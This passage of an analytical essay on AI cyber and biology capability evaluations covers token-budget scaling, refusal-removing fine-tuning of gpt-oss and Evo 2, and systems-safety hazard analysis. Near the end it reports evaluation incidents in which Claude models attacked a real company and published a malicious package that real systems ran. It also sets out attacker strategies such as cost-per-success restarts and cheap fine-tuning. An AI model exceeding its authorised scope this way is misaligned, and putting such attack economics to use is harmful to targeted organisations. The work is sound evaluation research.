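Repeated attempts did best on the small token budget, which left little room for correcting mistakes. With 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback solved at least 97.8% of the tasks, while longer reasoning and repeated attempts levelled off well below 100%. The task set is small, so a single task changes the score by almost seven percentage points. Dividing the budget differently also raised the score for longer reasoning to 86.7%.

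### The log-linear pattern

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing firm Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is called a log-linear pattern:

success rate ≈ a + c × log₂(tokens)

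Here a and c are constants that depend on the model and the tasks, and c is the gain from one doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so c is about 5.4 percentage points. If the line continued, reaching 100% would take another 13 doublings, or about 410 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, a single attempt would cost more than $80,000.

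The pattern makes sense if tasks differ widely in how many tokens they need. If those needs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the token limit adds the same number of tasks the system can solve.

The line has to level off, because no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. It levels off earlier if some tasks are beyond the model however much computation it uses. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes the full curve as S-shaped and nearly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. Repeating attempts produces the same shape, so a straight line isn't evidence that a model is using its extra tokens for anything more effective than that. The paper also distinguishes improvements that reach the same score with less computation, which move the curve to the left, from improvements that raise the level at which it flattens.

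### AISI's hacking tests

In the joint tests, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test with the smaller budget would have missed these successes, but a criminal could easily afford the larger one, since the most expensive run cost less than $60.

A bigger budget for each run isn't always the best use of the money. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this figure fell as the budget grew, then rose again, probably because the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker who knew which budget gave the lowest cost per success could stop each run there and start a new one.

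AISI has also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

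In this test, 18 months of new models added more steps than a tenfold increase in budget did. The newer models added eight steps, while a 59% gain on Opus 4.6's 9.8 steps would be about six. But a user can raise the budget right away, without waiting for someone to train a better model.

No model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The simulated network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to it, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected companies.

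### Longer tasks

Like METR, AISI measures models' time horizons in human working time, but on hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026), one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

That is a sixfold increase from 20 times the tokens. AISI had earlier estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every 4.7 months when it held the budget at 2.5 million tokens. At that pace, a sixfold increase from new models would take about a year.

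AISI estimates that, for the leading models together, the larger budget raises the horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain. In May, only six tasks in the suite took eight hours or more and the longest took 12, so the figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

The budget matters more on long tasks because they need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. A task that would take a human an hour typically needs millions of tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore interferes mainly with the longest tasks, which most resemble a real attack.

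A low token limit can also make progress look slower than it is. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

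AISI had chosen the low limit so that it could compare new results with old ones. Without a limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their horizons. One test can't easily both compare models over the years and measure the newest model's full ability, because a budget that keeps scores comparable will understate what that model can do.

### Tasks that gain little

Most of this evidence comes from hacking, where a model can usually tell whether something worked. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in other fields. It used one simple scaffold, summarised long conversations, and let a model submit up to 999 answers per run. The first two columns of results below show the effect of raising the budget above the usual one. The last two compare one long run with ten shorter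 runs that use the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Gain (points) | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
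| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

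On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models may have lacked the necessary medical knowledge, which more thinking wouldn't supply. The scaffold or the AI judge that scored the answers could also be responsible, and it's unclear from the experiment which of these explanations is correct.

Ten separate runs seem to help a lot on HealthBench, but only for someone who can pick out the best answer. Models often gave a good answer on this benchmark and then replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer of each run, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

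On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it. Even the 9.3 figure overstates the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer anywhere in the run, although the model had no way to identify which answer was correct.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026) shows that more computation at run time may not improve results when nobody can check the answers. Its tasks involve organising scattered information into a hierarchy. A higher reasoning setting didn't improve GPT-5.6 Terra's average score, and neither did combining three runs by majority vote, which tripled the cost. Choosing the best of the three by comparing them with the correct answer added 4.5 points, but users who don't already have the correct answer can't do this.

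This probably makes extra computation more dangerous in hacking than in biology, where attempts are harder to check.

### Older models gain less

In the joint tests by AISI and Irregular, models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger token budgets than newer ones did. Many earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so more tokens mostly led to more of the same errors.

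McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, both levelled off on the 32-step attack within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off much lower, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Performance did not plateau in the earlier AISI study of the same attack, but that study didn't include Mythos Preview.

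So the gap between strong and weak models often grows when all models get a larger budget. This supports the ranking claim, that differences between systems come mainly from the weights. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no planted route in, and its results also support the claim. With their safeguards turned off, the two Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

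However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A weaker model can also catch up with a stronger one when only the weaker model's user pays for the larger budget, as happened with MiMo.

### One long run or several

An agent that keeps working on a problem can build on what it has learned, but it can also get stuck. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured when starting again becomes better than continuing. They ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, and a program scored every attempt.

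They compared the agents with a method that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one user makes n attempts and another makes m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first user wins with odds of n to m. Liu and colleagues express this on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, and on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

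lead = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem, as long as scores don't tie. Several agents gained faster than this at first, but by the largest budgets all four gained more slowly when results from all the problems were combined. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to one approach early and then only refines it.

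One experiment on a packing problem compared ways of dividing 100 million tokens. Three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 points (a win rate of about 82%) and ten short sessions by 355 points (about 89%). Sessions therefore need to be long enough to make progress but not so long that the agent gets stuck. SCoRe's fresh conversations may have helped MiMo for a similar reason.

In one programming contest that Liu and colleagues recreated, the agents led early but nearly stopped improving before the end of their runs, which lasted up to three days. The ten best human contestants kept improving and eventually overtook them.

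### Exchanging training for run-time computation

A model with less training can sometimes match a better-trained one by using more tokens. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated this tradeoff to see whether legal limits on training computation would still work. A model trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 25 times (10^1.4) as much at run time to perform equally well.

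The estimate of 25 times comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 operations used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 used 1.6 million, which is only about 14 times as many. Both 14 and 25 fall within an older estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of 10 to 100 times. Drawing on their work, Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that multiplying run-time computation by 10 can improve performance as much as multiplying pretraining computation by 3 to 10.

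Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations completes a task using 1 million tokens, and that tokens cost 20 cents per million for every model. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, the costs would be:

| Training (operations) | Tokens needed | Cost of one task |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 million | $0.20 |
| 10^25 | 25 million | $5 |
| 10^24 | 630 million | $126 |

The second model costs $4.80 more than the first each time it performs the task, which adds up to $4.8 million for a company that performs it a million times. The extra cost is small for someone who needs only a few successful runs, so Ord thinks run-time computation matters most for misuse of that kind, such as getting information needed for a weapon. The real difference may be smaller, because models with less training are often smaller and cheaper per token.

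The last row is the least reliable, because run-time computation can replace training only over a limited range. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at every budget. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, likewise assumes that no amount of run-time computation can replace a large enough training run.

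How much a model gains from extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about nine times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same increase in tokens, but on an easier benchmark the smaller model gained more. So on at least some hard tasks, extra tokens are a poor substitute for training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, where adding computation at run time is better than more training only if the task is easy enough and there is a good way to score the answers.

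Repeated attempts at a task can replace much more training when the results are easy to check. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis leaves out repeated attempts, but Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates for them. When results are hard to check, repeated attempts can replace at most a factor of 10 in training computation, using about 28 times the run-time computation. Easy checking raises that limit to a factor of 1,000, using a million times the run-time computation. This is less efficient, since each factor of 10 takes 100 times the run-time computation, but it can improve a weak model much more. These estimates date from 2023 and may differ for current agents.

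### A ceiling at a stated budget

The ceiling claim, that testing at release finds the most a model will ever do, is false if the model's score was still rising when the testers stopped and a user can use more computation than they did. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. But they counted a model as still improving if it gained as little as one point for each tenfold increase in tokens, and a model that gains so little is close to its ceiling for practical purposes.

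The claim would be easier to defend if it named a budget, such as 50 million tokens per attempt. Testers can check that version directly when a run costs $10, but this is much harder for the longest tasks. One model used up to a billion tokens in MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and testers need many runs to get a reliable success rate.

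Falling prices will also let people buy more tokens for the same money, but this may happen fairly slowly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. Most of that fall comes from new and more efficient models, so it doesn't help someone using the old weights. Forethought estimates that the price of computing itself falls about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed sum buys twice as many tokens after two years, which would add about five points in AISI's example. Better software for running models could speed this up.

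A new scaffold could raise the highest score a model can reach much faster, even if the model's score has stopped rising. SCoRe did this for MiMo. A larger budget alone would hardly have helped MiMo, because it rarely used all the turns it already had.

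## What can further training after release add?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a new scaffold or a larger budget. It usually happens after release, and is often done by someone who had no part in the original training. People who think danger is fixed in training could count fine-tuning as training, and then they would be right no matter what it added. But a large gain from fine-tuning would still refute the ceiling claim about tests at release.

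The definition of latent capability, L(w; S, B), holds the weights w constant. To cover fine-tuning, it also needs a training budget T:

R(w; T) = max L(w′; S, B), for all weights w′ that someone can reach from w at a cost of at most T

If T is large enough to train a new model from scratch, the starting weights no longer matter, because the user can discard them. R is therefore informative about a particular model only when T is well below that amount.

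### Willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can make a model willing to do what it could already do, or it can make the model better at the task. Both raise its success rate on harmful requests:

success rate = share of requests attempted × success rate per attempt

Suppose a model attempts 5% of harmful requests and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, so it succeeds 2% of the time overall. If someone trains it to attempt every request, its overall success rate rises to 40%, although it is no more skilled. If more training then raises its success rate to 50%, only the last ten percentage points are new capability. Removing refusals may help a criminal more than the added skill does, but a developer can measure the effect of removing them before release by testing a version that doesn't refuse.

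*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. A fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%, but much of that increase came from its willingness to answer.

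Some open-weight models from 2026 hardly need further training to stop them from refusing dangerous tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits either. If a model already attempts a task, fine-tuning can help only by improving its ability to do it.

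### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They imagined an adversary who had skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train an equally good model from scratch. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and two others to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

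The researchers trained the biology version to answer questions using a web browser. They trained the hacking version on 264 competition challenges, giving it a command line with security tools and a browser that blocked pages containing the solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

Their main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology tests also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

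The fine-tuned biology model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's three other tests. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the best of the open-weight models but fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests, so the scores overstate how much biological skill the training added.

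In hacking, the improvement on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals for further training to remove. The browser helped little because the fine-tuned model didn't try it in 74% of runs, and it helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Training on solutions from a forerunner of o3 didn't help, although training smaller models on a stronger model's solutions had extended what they could do in maths.

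Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

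OpenAI had an interest in this result, but at least one flaw in the experiment biases it against OpenAI's conclusion, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison. Other flaws favour the conclusion, since the scaffolds were simple, the hacking practice included no unknown flaws in real software, and nobody tried putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that if models are only compared with their rivals, a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

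### Improving a hacking agent for $36

An attacker with far less money can still improve a model. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) limited the attacker to eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not get help from a stronger model or outside information.

They tested five kinds of improvement:

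- making more attempts
- allowing more turns per attempt
- having the model revise its prompt after each failure
- having the model redesign its own scaffold
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights, and the 36 test tasks came from a hacking competition for high-school students. With one attempt per task, the original agent solved 58%. The best method improved this score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

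The researchers had the model attempt 54 practice tasks, then fine-tuned it on the 33 successful runs. After five passes through these runs, it beat the original model on the test tasks at every number of attempts they measured. After ten passes, it did better on the practice tasks with one attempt but worse with many, because its attempts had become more alike. Yue and colleagues saw a similar loss after reinforcement learning in maths.

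Revising the prompt produced the largest gain, ahead of fine-tuning. But this method makes several attempts and checks each one, while the 58% baseline allows only one, so some of the gain comes from trying again. An attacker who gets only one try, perhaps because the target locks accounts after a failure, can't use it. Fine-tuning would still help in that case, but the attacker would first have to build practice tasks and test several training settings. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues therefore think that, on a small budget, most of the risk comes from what attackers do at run time.

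Other researchers got more from hacking practice than OpenAI did. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), training on only 486 successful runs raised scores on three hacking benchmarks by up to 9.9 percentage points. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that training on artificial examples made from people's written solutions closed the gap between open and proprietary models. OpenAI attributes its own small gain to the extensive agent training gpt-oss had already received. If that is right, outsiders gain most from fine-tuning when the developer has left useful training undone.

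### Genome models trained without human viruses

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. When choosing the training data, its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that the public model wouldn't help anyone design a dangerous virus. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how well this worked by fine-tuning the version with 7 billion weights on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

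They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. The median results were:

| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 viruses | 12 unseen human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

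The model learned the sequences it trained on but improved only slightly on new ones, where its lead over the control wasn't statistically significant. Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the versions had trained on that virus. The fine-tuned model ranked a true escape mutation above another mutation 59% of the time, while the other two did no better than chance. EVEscape, a tool built for this task, did so 80% of the time.

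How much ability returns depends on how closely the new data resemble the target, as Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Within 50 steps of fine-tuning on related species from the same genus, or 0.72 hours on an H100, Evo 2 predicted an unseen species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. When they left out a whole genus, perplexity fell by about 20% in one virus family, remaining above the level for harmless DNA, and didn't fall significantly in another. The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked resisted fine-tuning for much longer, though they were tested on knowledge rather than prediction.

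Wei, Che and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions of how mutations affect viruses with laboratory measurements. After 28.9 hours of fine-tuning, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But a simple statistical model using the original Evo 2's internal activity reached 0.159 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore have mostly brought out information already in the weights.

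The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the statistical model itself learned from thousands of measured mutations. The same method applied to Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on DNA sequences, gave a correlation of about 0.10. Only the difference of about 0.05 between the two models' results is evidence of knowledge specific to Evo 2. Even the best of these correlations is weak, and Wei, Che and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities are not readily exploitable.

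*ViroBench* (2026) gives another reason to think that models still learn something about viruses from filtered training data. In its virus classification tests, models trained on diverse viruses generally did best, but the largest Evo 2 model, with 40 billion weights, rivalled them. A model called AIDO.DNA also did well, though its training data contained no viral sequences. It may have learned from the remnants of old viruses that many organisms carry in their DNA.

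### The cost of further training

Coding agents are making this kind of fine-tuning easier. In March 2026, an AI engineer with no background in biology repeated the Evo 2 experiment in a weekend with Claude Code, for about $760. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that the agent never refused. Perplexity on unseen viruses fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a drop that again wasn't statistically significant. The engineer had access to published training code that Black's team had lacked, so it's unclear how much of the time saved was due to the agent. Righetti and colleagues think the actual risk is low, because other public models already do better on some of the worrying tasks.

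These amounts of computation are tiny compared with what the original training used. The 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 10^23 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, so 28.9 hours of fine-tuning takes at most about a thousandth of the original training's total.

Spending more on further training doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $9 million at the hourly GPU price in the $36 experiment. The adversary OpenAI imagined could spend a substantial fraction of that, yet the version trained for hacking hardly improved.

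Data can limit training more than computing power does. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train, while collecting its protein training data cost about $12 billion. Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model needs only the missing data, which is cheap to get if it is public, as the virus genomes were.

### A new model from the same base

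The largest recent gain came from a developer further training its own model. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, every improvement came from post-training, and scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Z.ai calls the hacking skill "emergent" in the card, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model on hacking tasks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards.

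Weeks earlier, AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, placed it 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the model and thought it had probably underestimated it slightly. The underestimate may have been slight for the weights AISI tested, but Z.ai soon got much more from the same base through further training. Few outsiders have Z.ai's data and training software, though another large laboratory might have achieved similar gains.

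For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that, before releasing a model's weights, developers test the most dangerous fine-tuned versions they can make.

### Does pretraining set the limit?

The hidden information in Evo 2 gives some support to the view that pretraining limits what later training can achieve. So does the model's failure to generalise to unfamiliar groups of viruses, since fine-tuning couldn't make up for everything the model had missed in pretraining. OpenAI's hacking result suggests only that the company's own post-training had left little for an outsider to add, not that the model had reached a limit set in pretraining.

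GLM-5.3 shows how far a model's first release can be from what its base allows. It doesn't refute the view that pretraining limits what later training can add, because the base model may already have been able to produce the same exploits on rare attempts. The clearest evidence against a strict limit is that Evo 2 later learned the 110 viral genomes, which its developers had deliberately left out of pretraining. However, it mostly learned those particular sequences, and little of that knowledge carried over to other viruses.

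The ceiling claim held up fairly well for gpt-oss against the methods OpenAI had in 2025. Anyone can download the model's weights, so researchers could repeat the hacking experiment with current training methods. If the model improved a lot, that would show that OpenAI's methods hadn't reached its limit.

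## Is the hazard in the model or in the whole system?

Weights, tools, scaffolds, run-time computation and fine-tuning can all contribute to a dangerous capability, but a capability isn't by itself a hazard. In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate, which harms nobody unless a patient is connected to it. Some people conclude from examples like this that danger is a property of whole systems and not of models.

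### Safety as a property of systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out an influential version of the systems view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system, so an inspector can't tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve.

Leveson also separates safety from reliability. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but a system made entirely of reliable components can still have an accident. In one of her examples, a computer controlling a chemical reactor was programmed to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls as they were. It received a minor fault signal just after the catalyst went in, when it had only begun to increase the cooling water. It therefore kept the cooling low, and the reactor overheated and released its contents, even though every component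 had done what its designers asked.

An unreliable component can also make a system safer, as Kimi K3's unreliability over long hacking tasks may have done.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, such as an operator, a computer or a regulator, acts on a process and gets feedback from it. The controller's information about the state of the process is called its process model. Accidents happen when controllers don't enforce the constraints that keep the system out of hazardous states, often because a process model is wrong.

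Roel Dobbe applied these ideas to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that technical choices about a model or algorithm can't by themselves make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must include the people and institutions around it.

### A short hazard analysis

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's method for finding failures of control before they cause an accident. It works for a coding agent like the one that repaired auth.ts, supposing the agent also has open internet access.

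The analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid, which here could be damage to a stranger's computers and theft of the user's passwords. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. In one, the agent can change systems that nobody has authorised it to touch. In another, it holds passwords and can send data to any address.

Next comes a diagram of who controls what. The user instructs the agent, the scaffold turns the model's text into actions, and the results of those actions return as feedback. For each action, the analyst asks whether it would be hazardous to omit it, to perform it, to perform it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Some of the answers would be:

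| Question | Unsafe action | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted? | The agent reaches a stranger's server and doesn't stop to report it | The scaffold blocks addresses outside the task |
| Performed? | The agent publishes code on a public site to advance its task | Publishing requires the user's approval |
| Wrong time? | The agent runs a downloaded program before anyone has checked it | The scaffold runs only programs on an approved list |
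| Too long? | The agent goes on using a password after the job is finished | Passwords expire with the job |

Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. The agent might publish code because its prompt wrongly describes the public site as a simulation, because the scaffold's summary left out an instruction not to publish, or because training rewarded finishing tasks by any means. Only the last cause is in the model's weights. Requiring the user's approval before publishing would guard against all three, if the user reads what they approve.

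In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent. He found that it can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss. That is a reason to use STPA, although an analysis on paper can't show how many accidents the method would prevent.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

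*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a related argument about misuse. A phishing email looks like any other email. The malicious part is the linked web page or the attachment, and neither is in the model's input. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

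Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links, belong outside the model. They also want testers to find out what new things attackers could do with a model instead of asking whether it can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". They think outsiders should lead this work, since a developer that builds the strongest possible attack system may learn that its product is dangerous in a way it can't fix.

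They limit the claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. They also say that training models to behave well isn't useless.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context. Choosing between them takes skill, and he finds blanket statements that rule out either one unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and they differ mainly over how often safety measures should be applied to the model.

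The model is probably the right place to stop misuse more often now than in 2024. The phishing argument works because the model handles only one harmless-looking piece of the attack. An agent that carries out a whole attack reads the files, chooses the targets and receives the results, so it has much more of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said models lack. An attacker can still hide some of that context, for example by splitting the task between several models or describing a real target as a test.

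Narayanan and Kapoor also recommended measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already allow. They rated the marginal risk of open models for automated vulnerability detection as low. They did so before Big Sleep and Mythos, so anyone using their method today would have to measure it again.

### Does context-dependence take the capability out of the model?

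In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) take the systems view further. They argue that the decisive failure in a break-in is that the harness or the target didn't properly limit what the agent was allowed to do. Blaming "dangerous model weights", they write, mistakes "an execution-boundary failure for a weight-level property".

They are right that better limits could stop many attacks, but it doesn't follow that the weights aren't dangerous. Suppose that a particular hazard exists only when four conditions hold together:

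hazard = skill AND a tendency or instruction to attack AND access AND no working constraint

Removing any one of these parts removes the hazard, so each is necessary for this combination and none is sufficient alone. Showing that the hazard needs a missing constraint therefore doesn't rule out that it also needs the skill. If it did, the same reasoning would rule out the missing constraint, since an unguarded connection is harmless when the agent can't do anything with it.

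The philosopher J. L. Mackie analysed causes of this sort in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). A short circuit starts a house fire only if something flammable is nearby and no sprinkler puts it out. Other things could also have burned the house down, but the short circuit is still a cause of the fire. Wiring can be dangerous even though most of the danger depends on what surrounds it. Similarly, a model's hacking skill still matters when the model does damage, even if a human expert could have done the same damage without the model.

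Latent capability, L(w; S, B), already accounts for context because it is defined only for given systems S and a given budget B. But when S and B are the same for two models, any difference in L comes from their weights.

To find out what contributed to a hazard, researchers can replace either the model's weights or the system around them and keep the rest the same. If the hazard disappears, the part they replaced contributed to it. Both parts can contribute at once, as when GPT-4 Turbo and Naptime each needed the other. Two sets of incidents in 2026 gave researchers a chance to make such comparisons.

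### An internet connection left on by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to attack fictional targets in test environments supplied by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. They also ran without the classifiers that Anthropic uses to safeguard its public products.

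In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

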